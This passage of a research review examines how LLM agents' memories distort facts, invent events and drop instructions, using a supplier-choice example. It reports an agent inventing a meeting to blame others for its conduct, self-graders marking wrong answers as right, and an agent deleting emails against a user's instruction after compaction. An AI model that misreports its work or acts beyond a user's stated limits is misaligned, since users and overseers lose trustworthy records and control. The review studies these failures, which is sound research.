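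People may distort the facts of a decision even when someone else made it. Svenson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *Information about expert decision and post-decision distortion of facts of own decision*, used a similar problem with two terminally ill patients. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants distorted the facts whether they or doctors had made the decision. Similarly, Benney and Henkel found that people favoured an assigned option if they believed the assignment was in their best interest. These findings are relevant to agents because the model that rewrites a record often did not make the choice and only reads that the agent chose A.

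### Notes made before, during and after a decision

Suppose the agent copies each price and guarantee into a table as it reads the suppliers' websites, before comparing them. It has no favourite yet to slant the figures towards. If A's guarantee has become 99.9% by April, a later rewrite probably changed it.

DeKay and colleagues' results suggest that notes the agent takes while comparing the suppliers could favour whichever supplier is ahead. After reading about A's low price and phone support, the agent might describe A's ten-day set-up as "fairly quick". The log would still contain the right number, but a model that later rewrites the notes without the log could turn "fairly quick" into a factual error, such as "a few days".

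A record written after the decision could contain that early slant and add to it, because the model is now explaining a choice already made. A researcher could separate the slant introduced at each stage by saving the notes from each one and comparing them with the suppliers' websites. No known study has done this for an agent's choices.

### How a rewrite changes a fact

Suppose the log from 3 March also contains three tentative remarks. This invented example shows how they might change as a model rewrites its notes.

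| In the log | After one rewrite | After several rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| A plans to raise its uptime guarantee to 99.9% in May. | A is raising its uptime guarantee to 99.9%. | A guarantees 99.9% uptime. |
| A will probably keep its price at $410. | A expects to keep its price at $410. | A's price is fixed at $410. |
| I slightly prefer A. | I preferred A. | A was clearly the better option. |

Each change is small enough to look like ordinary editing, but together they leave the charity with a record of a guarantee that A doesn't yet offer and a fixed price that A never promised.

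Memory systems can turn plans into events. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a user, Sharon Brown, who hoped to set up a sports academy. The system recorded that she was actively building one. Another user had modified his car's engine and suspension and was learning about body modifications, but the system recorded that he was modifying the engine, suspension and body.

There is also some evidence for the loss of "probably". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested models on rewriting texts, not on maintaining a memory store. Certainty changed more after five successive rewrites than after one, because the model worked from its own previous version each time instead of the original. In one set of 800 comparisons, GPT-5.4 nano made the text more certain in 7.2% of cases and less certain in none.

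Even the form of a verb can carry this kind of information. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first hints that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model stored the "am working" version as "works" and left the other unchanged, and the reverse never happened. All 11 models showed this one-way loss, as did three systems with persistent stores. In the supplier case, "A is charging $410" might refer to a temporary offer, while "A charges $410" sounds like the normal price.

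Much less evidence supports the third row of the table. Lam and colleagues illustrate how repeated summarising could turn a mild preference into a strong one, but their paper is conceptual and does not measure this effect.

A memory system can also attach a number to the wrong thing. One of Liu and Zhao's users was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but the system recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The violin and the four months both came from the conversation, and the entry passed a check against the passages the system had cited. A model that gave A the 99.99% guarantee from B's list would make much the same mistake.

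### Error rates in extraction and updating

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often memory systems make errors when first extracting facts and when updating them. They invented 20 users, generated long conversations about the users' lives, and ran these through six systems with persistent stores. GPT-4o compared the stored entries with a reference list. The results below are for the shorter of two sets of conversations. Zep's software did not allow the extraction test.

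| System | Accuracy of all extracted entries | Accuracy of entries matching a reference fact | Updates made correctly | Updates made wrongly | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 60.9% | 86.3% | 25.5% | 0.45% | 74.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 61.9% | 87.2% | 24.5% | 0.26% | 75.2% |
| Memobase | 32.3% | 92.2% | 5.2% | 0.55% | 94.3% |
| MemOS | 59.6% | 86.3% | 62.1% | 0.42% | 37.5% |
| Supermemory | 60.8% | 90.3% | 16.4% | 1.15% | 82.5% |
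| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 0.42% | 52.3% |

Extraction accuracy was below 62% for every system, but that measure covers everything the systems stored, including entries that matched nothing on the reference list. The second column is a better guide to fact distortion because it covers only entries that corresponded to a fact worth keeping. On those entries, the systems lost only 8% to 14% of the marks.

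For updates, the small share of errors understates how often systems get a fact wrong when they change it. Most systems missed more than half of the updates, often because they had never stored the earlier fact. Among the updates a system did make, the share it got wrong ranged from about 0.7% for MemOS to nearly 10% for Memobase. MemOS also made the most correct updates, and several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind it.

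For a decision record, a missed update can even be an advantage, because it preserves the price that the agent saw when it chose.

### Several rounds of rewriting

Liu and Zhao first examined 400 unedited memory entries, half of them from Chen and colleagues' conversations. Between 17% and 21% of the entries lacked support even after they searched more of the earlier conversation. They then counted how often models that repeatedly rewrote stored memories changed when something happened or whether it was planned, uncertain or real.

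To see whether the errors merely added up, we can compare their results with a simple calculation. If each pass introduces an error into a share p of the entries that are still correct, and no later pass repairs it, then after n passes the share with an error is:

share with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The last column below uses the error rate at extraction as p and counts five passes: extraction and four rewrites.

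| Model | Type of change | At extraction | By round 4 | Expected if the rate stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Time | 8.4% | 69.7% | 36% |
| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or real | 15.8% | 78.1% | 58% |
| Qwen | Time | 7.0% | 91.1% | 30% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or real | 12.0% | 92.6% | 47% |

The errors grew much faster than the calculation predicts. Later rewrites may do more damage than the first, perhaps because merging several entries gives the model more chances to connect them wrongly. But Liu and Zhao warn that the entries and settings also differed between rounds, so their figures don't show that rewriting caused all of the growth. Both models are also fairly small, with about 30 billion parameters.

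Models asked to check each entry against the conversation before it was stored still accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported entries, depending on the model and the method. Stricter checking led Gemma to reject nearly all of a set of valid entries. When the researchers asked it to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested rewriting on puzzles, which gives a clearer measure of harm. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI without any memory. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions supplied, and rewrote its stored lessons after each one. By the tenth round, it could solve only about 54% of them. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results in the body of the paper show that this was the share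 it solved.)

The researchers had picked puzzles the model could already solve, so some decline might have been bad luck on a second attempt. But when GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. The two versions used the same solutions and differed in how the model turned them into memory.

A separate experiment on a stream of puzzles, also with GPT-5.4, restricted what the model could do to its store.

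| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edit old entries as it added new ones | 43.2% |
| Add entries but not edit or delete, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep full records of past episodes, with no rewriting | 76.6% |

*Useful Memories Become Faulty* calls editing old entries the most damaging single step, but its figures don't clearly support this. Stopping the edits gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries as well gained another 20. So mistakes in early entries may do much of their harm by influencing what the model writes next. An agent that reads "A was clearly the better option" before summarising new information about A could be affected in the same way, even if it never edits that line.

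Accuracy also declined in more capable agents. In a further test where agents had full control of their own memory stores, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without memory. These stores contained lessons for solving puzzles, and losing accuracy on a puzzle isn't the same as misremembering a choice. A record of which supplier offered what is closer to the full episodes, which held up best.

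### When a distorted entry reaches the answer

Liu and Zhao also measured how a distorted memory affects another model that relies on it. They gave the model a correct entry, a distorted one or none, kept the rest of the context window the same, and asked a question whose answer the distortion changed. Compared with the correct entry, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for Gemma, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama.

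These increases are so large partly because the researchers chose questions that the distorted entry would answer wrongly and gave the models no other record to check it against. The result shows that a model reading "A guarantees 99.9% uptime" is unlikely to recognize that this was once only a plan. It doesn't measure how often distorted memories cause failures in normal use. Missing entries were just as harmful when a question depended on them, raising failures by 92.8 to 99.5 points, so deleting every doubtful entry would not be a good remedy.

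Subtler changes have less consistent effects. In Panthi and colleagues' planned test, GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of notes with "works" and 40% of notes with "is working". The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, reversed for another model, and absent for others.

### A study in which rewriting helped

Zou (2026) found in *Can an LLM dream?* that rewriting can greatly improve recall. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it read the day's transcript and edited its persistent store by adding, updating and merging items. After ten nights, it correctly answered 76% of questions about facts from the conversations, compared with 14% without rewriting.

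But the condition without rewriting kept only the most recent turns that fitted under a size limit, which rose from 19,500 tokens on the first night to 117,000 on the last. By the end, it had room for less than one of the ten days. The agent could not search the earlier turns, which probably explains why it missed most of the answers. The comparison shows that rewriting the record works better than discarding nine tenths of it, but not that it works better than keeping the full record.

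Zou also compared answers given in the evening, when the day's transcript was still available, with answers given the next morning from memory alone. Accuracy fell by about 8 points overnight. This drop is a more useful estimate of how much rewriting reduces accuracy, although it doesn't separate facts the model changed from facts it left out.

The damage didn't keep growing either. Recall was between 59% and 89% for facts one to ten nights old, with no downward trend. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid drift in Liu and Zhao's figures. The difference may be partly because Claude Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than Gemma or Qwen, and could leave old items alone while it edited others. The questions may also have missed some of the damage. If a user asks where she works, "Corvida" is correct even if the note has lost the hint that her job is temporary. Similarly, an agent could recall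 that A's price was $410 but forget that it would only "probably" stay there.

Rewriting did poorly when the transcript contained believable mistakes. Zou changed details in 40% of the turns before each night's rewrite, and final recall fell from 76% to 60%. Even on questions where at least one turn with the right answer was still intact, the agent answered only 40% correctly, compared with 75% when nothing had been altered. Adding passages from *Moby-Dick* instead had no consistent effect, because the model identified them as out of place.

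### Whether the drift favours the chosen option

Models clearly distort facts when they write and rewrite memory, but no known study shows that the distortion is choice-supportive, meaning that stored facts drift towards the option an agent chose. Liu and Zhao, Panthi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all studied facts about users, so there was no rejected option that an error could make look worse. The puzzle experiments had no rejected option either, and Zou didn't score errors by whether they supported a choice.

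The drift seems to be towards greater certainty and permanence, which could indirectly favour A. A looks better if "A will probably keep its price" loses its "probably", but worse if "A may have another outage" becomes "A has repeated outages". When a log contains as many tentative hopes as tentative worries about each supplier, losing the qualifications shouldn't help either supplier overall.

An agent that has started to prefer A might not write such a balanced log. It could record more possible benefits of A and more possible problems with B, all properly qualified. If a later model dropped every qualification, for A and B alike, the record would still favour A. The bias would come from the agent's early notes, and the rewriting would only make those possibilities look like facts.

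A researcher could test this with a balanced log that contained equally tentative good and bad points about both suppliers. One copy would record A as the choice, another B, and a third no choice at all. A model would rewrite each copy five times, and the researcher would then count the changed facts:

drift score = (changes favouring A − changes favouring B) / all changes

Suppose 20 facts change in each copy. If 13 of the changes favour A when A is the recorded choice, the score is 0.3. If 13 favour B when B is the recorded choice, the score is −0.3, and the drift has followed the recorded choice. If the score is 0.3 in all three copies, the model favours A for some other reason, such as giving more weight to A's low price than to B's uptime.

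## False memories: invented explanations and lessons from chance

Rewriting distorts facts already in a record. An agent can also add false information, for example when it has to explain why a task failed. Suppose a power failure at supplier A takes the charity's site offline for two hours on 20 April. Here are three notes the agent might save.

| Note | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "In March, A's sales team promised there would be no outages this spring." | Nobody promised this. It is an invented fact. |
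| "The site went down because I uploaded the photo archive that morning." | The agent did upload the archive, but that didn't cause the outage. It is a wrong diagnosis. |
| "A had an outage. For the next site, choose the supplier with the better uptime guarantee." | The outage happened, but it doesn't show that choosing A was a mistake. It is an unsound lesson. |

Two hours offline in a month is within A's 99.5% uptime guarantee, and the agent accepted that risk on 3 March.

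Only the invented promise is a false memory as Lind and colleagues define it. It also makes A look better, so it is choice-supportive. The upload note describes the events correctly but gives the wrong cause, and the uptime note is a bad conclusion from an accurate record.

In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "false memory" more broadly. They say an agent has a false memory when it applies a belief where the belief no longer holds, as when a self-driving system uses its American experience on British roads. Psychologists wouldn't call this a false memory, because that experience may be accurate.

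### Remembering what you would have done

In the studies Lind and colleagues reviewed, people took the memory test without knowing how their choice had turned out. But an agent often knows the outcome of a decision by the time someone asks about it, so studies of people who knew the outcome are also relevant.

In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) had 300 people search a grid of 36 squares for hidden black ones while touching as few white ones as possible. After three more rounds with other grids, the researchers showed them where the black squares in the first grid had been and offered up to $2 for repeating their original guesses in order. People had touched an average of 13.78 white squares in the first round but touched only 8.61 in their reconstructions, although typically just over two minutes had passed.

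Hurrying to finish doesn't fully explain the missing errors, because another 49 people estimated their errors before starting the reconstruction and guessed 7.29 on average, when the true figure was 12.49. People had some idea that they were leaving errors out, since 60% said they had touched fewer white squares the second time. But those who thought they had touched the same number both times had left out almost five.

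A reconstruction with fewer errors also has fewer clicks, so this could be ordinary forgetting. A second experiment avoided the problem by having 100 people choose one of three boxes in every trial. One box held gems, which were worth points, and the others held worthless stones. People then went through the same trials again and tried to repeat their choices. They correctly recalled 70% of the choices that had won gems and 63% of those that had not, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

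One of the three box positions never held gems, and people gradually learned to avoid it. Sawa and colleagues looked at trials where someone had found the gems but later misremembered which box they had chosen. Of the two boxes they could pick by mistake, people picked the one in the position that never held gems about 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. Each box also had a number showing how many gems or stones it contained. When people misremembered a choice, they picked the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes about 65% of the time.

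People seem to mix what they remember doing with what they think they would have done, or would do now. Sawa and colleagues suggest that one way to recall a decision is to make it again. This works well if a person still decides the same way, but it fails if they have learned something since.

People probably don't do this on purpose. In a third experiment, the researchers marked the winning box while people were trying to recall their choices. Anyone who wanted to look successful could have picked it, yet the gap between remembered successes and failures stayed about the same (69% and 62%). People were also more confident in their correct memories of successes than in their correct memories of failures.

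These experiments tested memory for the choice, not for what the options were like. Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020), whom Sawa and colleagues cite, found that months after an IQ test, people recalled correctly answering questions they had never seen, which is closer to a false memory.

An agent could make a similar mistake if its notes don't name the choice. By late April, supplier A has raised its price to $480 and had an outage, so an agent that infers its March choice by deciding again may conclude that it picked B. A line saying "chose supplier A" prevents this, but it doesn't record why. If asked, the agent may give whatever arguments for A seem best in April, including some it never considered in March.

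### Meetings and failures that never happened

In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March the agent mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, the company that helped run the experiment, but no one named Sarah worked there. The agent then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it offered to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products.

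Staff pointed out that the agent couldn't wear clothes. The agent then wrote in its notes that it had met with Anthropic's security team and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. This meeting never took place. The agent gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

The meeting is a clear case of a false memory in an agent's stored notes. In it, someone else was to blame for the agent's behaviour, which is an excuse a person might also make. But it is one episode with an old model, and Anthropic could not say what triggered it. The invented events also did not involve a choice between options.

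*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested when models invent failures. Five models were asked to improve the software around a game-playing agent by adding checks against illegal moves. In the main tests, every move was legal and labelled as legal, so the models should have added nothing. With featureless games, they never added the check for breaches of a "special rule" in 60 runs. When the same square happened to come up repeatedly in a few of the games, they added the check in 15 of 60 runs and cited breaches that had not occurred.

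One model, GLM-5.1, produced 11 of those 15 errors, and two of the five models made none. The errors also depended on three conditions:

- The pattern resembled a rule in real board games, some of which restrict repeated moves. Patterns that didn't resemble a rule, such as moves along a diagonal, caused no errors in 180 runs.
- The instructions didn't say that the list of rules was complete.
- The instructions referred to "failing games".

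Removing any one of these stopped the errors when a model made a single proposal. In a loop that could add checks but never remove them, the false check came back even with neutral instructions, and then stayed.

The models could see all the games, so they weren't misremembering anything. But the invented breach had lasting effects, as a false memory would. If the charity asks its agent every month what went wrong with supplier A, the question implies that something did, and the agent may invent a problem in a month when there wasn't one.

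### Reflections on the wrong task

After each failed attempt, an agent using Reflexion, a method from 2023, writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Every attempt began with the correct description of the task.

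Fifty of the tasks required at least one reflection. The agent got stuck on 16 of these, which Dixit and colleagues define as at least half of the later reflections being near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

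The tomato is an invented fact inside a wrong diagnosis, so it matches the human category of false memory. The figure of 0 out of 121 is harder to interpret, because Dixit and colleagues counted a reflection as false whenever it did not name the object. "I should have searched the drawers first" would count as false, even if it was true. A reflection could also name the mug correctly and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

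To fix this, the researchers used a program to find the agent's failures instead of relying on the agent to diagnose itself. The program searched the log for actions that had received the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating, then listed these failures in the prompt for the next reflection. The agent now named the right object in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the average share of near copies fell from 64% to 10%. But it solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, compared with 2 when it had no memory.

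The rise to 86% came partly from the new prompt, which stated the task and told the model to name exact objects. GPT-4o-mini, a slightly better model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, using the original method. But it also solved only 2 of the tasks, so naming the right object wasn't enough.

It is unclear how much harm the false reflections did. Two tasks took the original agent 7 and 8 attempts but only one attempt without memory, which suggests that the reflections hindered it. However, the paper's results for the full set of 16 tasks are inconsistent. It reports that the original agent solved none of them within ten attempts, but it also lists twelve of them as solved in ten attempts or fewer. If the list is right, the agent did much better with its mistaken reflections than in the later runs without them.

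Dixit and colleagues think agents invent explanations because they get little information about what went wrong. In ALFWorld's household tasks, the agent learned only that it had failed, and its reflections got stuck 32% of the time. The rate was 17% on programming problems, where tests showed which case had failed, and 82% for online shopping. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the supplier case, a "site down" alert leaves the agent to guess the cause, whereas a report from A about the power failure gives the agent that information.

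*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that ambiguous requests could also lead agents to misunderstand a task and write incorrect memories, which then carried over into later tasks.

### Agents that mark their own work

Often nobody tells an agent whether it succeeded, so it has to grade its own attempt before storing it as an example for next time. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then judge their answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as right, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers did not check all the models' answers in the same way, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models.

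In a memory store, a generous grade can cause further mistakes, because the agent will treat the wrong answer as a good example. Asadolahi and colleagues model this as a loop. If the agent's error rate is e, it marks a share ℓ of its wrong answers as right, and it marks a share s of its right answers as right, then among the entries it trusts:

share that are wrong = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

They tested the model with an agent that wrote database queries. Its estimated error rate was 0.32 when none of the examples it trusted were wrong, with ℓ at 0.76 and s at 0.90. From these values, the formula predicts that 28% of trusted examples will be wrong. But wrong examples also raised the agent's error rate, by 0.38 times their share of the trusted examples, so a 28% share raises it to about 0.43. Putting 0.43 back into the formula gives 39%, and after more rounds the share settles at 45%. In the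 real store, 42% of trusted examples were wrong, which is close to this prediction.

Even so, the agent answered slightly more queries correctly with its memory (54.0%) than without it (52.4%). Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a program lowered the grades of suspicious entries, such as queries that had crashed or returned nothing.

Asking other models to regrade the factual answers helped much less than checking those answers against retrieved documents. The more capable models tended to overrate the same answers the original model had overrated. When three of them agreed on a grade, they were right only 21% of the time.

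A wrong grade is closer to a wrong diagnosis than to a false memory, since the agent may have stored its query exactly as it wrote it. This time, the error makes the agent look better than it should.

### A good choice with bad luck

People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. An agent that writes lessons from its results could do the same and later act on those lessons. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task offered two tools that cost the same. A log showed that one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the other in 50% to 70%.

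The experiment had four steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a failure.
2. A model read that run and wrote a lesson. The instructions came from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, which uses one prompt after a success and another after a failure.
3. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. The note was either a lesson or an irrelevant fact.
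4. The model said which tool it would use first in the next run.

Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers in total. They picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had a lesson drawn from a chance failure of the better tool. That rate was 0.4% when they had either an irrelevant note or a lesson drawn from a success.

To separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of simply hearing about a failure, Nakayashiki compared how much the outcome mattered with each kind of note:

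effect = (failure − success, with the lesson) − (failure − success, with the irrelevant note)

When the better tool had succeeded, models picked the worse one 0.1% of the time with either note. The effect is therefore (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. The lesson had this effect only alongside a report of the failure. When the new session read the same lesson with a report that the better tool had succeeded, it picked the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

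Models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each one picked the worse tool after the better tool had failed. The last two columns are for lessons written with altered instructions.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson from the failure | Told to judge the decision | Same prompt for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
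| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
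| Average | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the table can't show whether the weaker results came from bad lessons or from misreading them. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. In another, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. That advice is sound, but in the next session the model misapplied it to a new run and started with the worse tool.

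Switching tools wasn't always a clear mistake either. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, which had no such statement, the effect was 18.1 points. In those tasks, a recent failure might mean that the tool is currently broken, so trying the other one is defensible. Most of the 11.2 points therefore came from tasks where the switch was at least arguable. But the lesson added no evidence to what was already available in the new session, and models with an irrelevant note almost never switched.

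Nakayashiki also tested the opposite kind of luck, in which the worse tool happened to succeed. Models then picked it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason for the difference from unlucky failures is that, after a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to reflect on why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future. Like "failing games" in Wang and colleagues' instructions, this wording implies that there was something to fix. After a lucky success, the log still shows plainly that the other tool is better.

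The results with altered instructions fit this explanation. One version told the model to judge whether the decision was sound based only on what the agent knew beforehand, which lowered the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same prompt for successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. This lowered the average to 3.1%, but it isn't clear which of the two changes was responsible. Neither version made much difference for Mistral Large 4.

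In these tests, a failure never meant that the better tool had become worse. An agent that can write "nothing needs to change" might also write it when a tool has permanently broken. For the charity, the test would be whether the agent ignores a two-hour outage at A but still reacts if A starts going down every week.

The conditions were also favourable, because the new session could check every lesson against a complete log. An agent whose notes contained the lesson about uptime but not the reasoning from 3 March would have no record to check that lesson against.

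### For or against the choice

A choice-supportive bias would make models stay with the tool they had used before, whatever the result. Nakayashiki found that lessons instead moved models away from a good choice after a failure, and found no sign that models were more likely to stay with a bad choice after a lucky success.

This is limited evidence against the bias, because Nakayashiki measured the next choice rather than memory of the last one. The prompt also said only that a tool "was used" in the previous run, without saying who had picked it. In other experiments, models favoured answers and actions that appeared as their own, but here little marked the earlier choice as the model's own.

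The agents that graded themselves did lean towards their own answers. They had no outside report on their performance, whereas the models in Nakayashiki's experiment knew that the run had failed. An agent may therefore favour its past choices when it has to judge them itself, but judge them harshly once it learns of a bad result. The people in Sawa and colleagues' experiments also knew how their choices had turned out, but they tended to forget the failures. An agent with a written record of a failure can't forget it in that way, and may blame the choice instead.

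No one knows whether a lesson against a choice also changes what an agent remembers about the options. After the outage, an agent that reads "choose the supplier with the better uptime guarantee" might credit B with A's phone support or daily backups, the reverse of a choice-supportive error. A researcher could test this by adding the lesson to half the copies of a record that lists features without naming their suppliers, then asking new sessions which supplier offered what.

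## Selective forgetting: what records and summaries drop

The two-line summary of the supplier decision contains no errors, but it lists three points in favour of supplier A and none against. If the charity asks in April whether A was the right choice, the agent has nothing on file to suggest that it wasn't. It is less clear that people forget in this one-sided way than that they misattribute features.

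### Mixed evidence from people

In the experiment with job candidates, blind dates and roommates, Mather and colleagues also checked how many of the real features students recognised, even if they attributed a feature to the wrong option. These are the results for good features.

| Scenario | Chose A: recognised A's | Chose A: recognised B's | Chose B: recognised A's | Chose B: recognised B's | Average advantage for chosen option |
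|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind dates | 83% | 65% | 74% | 80% | 12 points |
| Roommates, second group | 87% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 5 points |
| Roommates, rejection | 85% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 3.5 points |
| Job candidates | 83% | 79% | 82% | 85% | 3.5 points |
| Roommates, first group | 87% | 89% | 84% | 91% | 2.5 points |

The advantage was statistically significant for the blind dates and for the second and third rows of roommates combined, but not for the other two. The effect was largest for the blind dates, but that test included only two good features of each person. The researchers found no significant effect for bad features in any scenario. An agent with the same bias would forget B's automatic scaling but still remember A's six-hour outage.

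Mather and colleagues cite some older experiments that found selective recall. In one from 1964, people chose between two job candidates and later recalled more of the qualities in which their chosen candidate had been better. In another, people heard an unsolved detective story and later recalled more of the clues against the character they had judged guilty. But Depping and Freund found no such bias in free recall, and in Gray and DeKay's main analysis the forgetting favoured the rejected option. These findings are too mixed to predict much about agents, whose records lose information differently from human memory anyway.

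### Never written, later deleted, or not retrieved

Suppose the agent's answer in April leaves out B's automatic scaling. The model that wrote the notes on 3 March may never have saved that feature, a later rewrite may have deleted it, or the search may not have returned it from the store. The charity gets the same answer in each case, so an investigator has to look for the feature in the first version of the notes, then in the latest version, and then in the text the model received.

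In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) traced one wrong answer to its causes. A simulated user had mentioned a budget app and the bank it worked with. Many sessions later, six of seven memory systems named a bank connected to someone else's app. The researchers then gave each model the relevant entries from its own store. Three systems now answered correctly, so their searches had missed information they needed. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation, so the fault lay in what they had written or kept.

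One of those three, Mem0, had saved the names of both banks. But it had no entry linking the right bank to the user's app, and its entry about the wrong bank began with "It" without identifying what "It" referred to. *Relevant but Incomplete* (2026) found the same problem in shortened prompts, where 30.5% of the sentences that a compression method kept referred to something the method had removed. An agent reading the note "It includes automatic scaling" would have to guess the supplier, so forgetting can also lead to misattribution.

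Zhu and colleagues also counted how many of a user's facts were missing from memory after 50 sessions, whether the system had never saved them or had lost them later.

| How the system stores memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, searched when needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 10% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| Notes that the model edits itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
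| One summary, rewritten every session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

The newer models were much better at keeping their own notes, but not reliably better at summaries. The last two systems lost a lot of information partly because the researchers limited each summary to about 2% of the length of the conversations it replaced.

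### When loss is selective

A record that loses 90% of its facts isn't necessarily biased. Loss is selective when reasons for the choice survive at a different rate from reasons against it:

selectivity = share of reasons for the choice that survive − share of reasons against it that survive

A's five strengths and B's five weaknesses are reasons for choosing A, and the other ten features are reasons against. The two-line summary keeps three of the ten reasons for and none of the ten against, so its selectivity is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

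One summary is weak evidence, though, because a program that kept three of the twenty features at random would keep three that favour A about one time in ten. A researcher would need many summaries of the same log. It would also help to count the features kept for each supplier, because selectivity, like the raw score for attributions, is zero for a record that keeps everything about A and nothing about B.

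Even a score that stays high over many summaries doesn't show that the choice affected which details were lost. The summaries may keep A's price because the charity has a strict budget, in which case they would also keep it if the record said the agent chose B. To check, a researcher could change the recorded choice to B, with an equally long explanation, and see whether the summaries then keep details that favor B instead.

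### Instructions lost in compaction

Researchers have studied the loss of users' instructions more closely than the loss of reasons for decisions. An agent can usually keep working after losing either.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions while the full conversation was in its context window. After compaction replaced the conversation with a summary and the user sent a message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

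For a larger test, ConPACT, the researchers added one instruction to the start of conversations of about 100,000 tokens, shortened the conversations by various methods, and checked whether the instruction was still there. On average, it survived 17% of the time. Two simpler methods that don't write a summary kept almost none of the instructions. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it was almost certain to lose an instruction given at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer conversations, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the conditions.

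Several things affected survival:

- **Length.** In one set of conversations, about 90% of instructions survived when the text was only 10,000 tokens long, and the rate fell as the text grew.
- **Position.** Most methods kept an instruction more often when it came near the end, closer to the request for a summary.
- **Wording.** With one model and prompt, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised survival from 9% to 22%.
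- **Subject.** Instructions about how to work survived least often.

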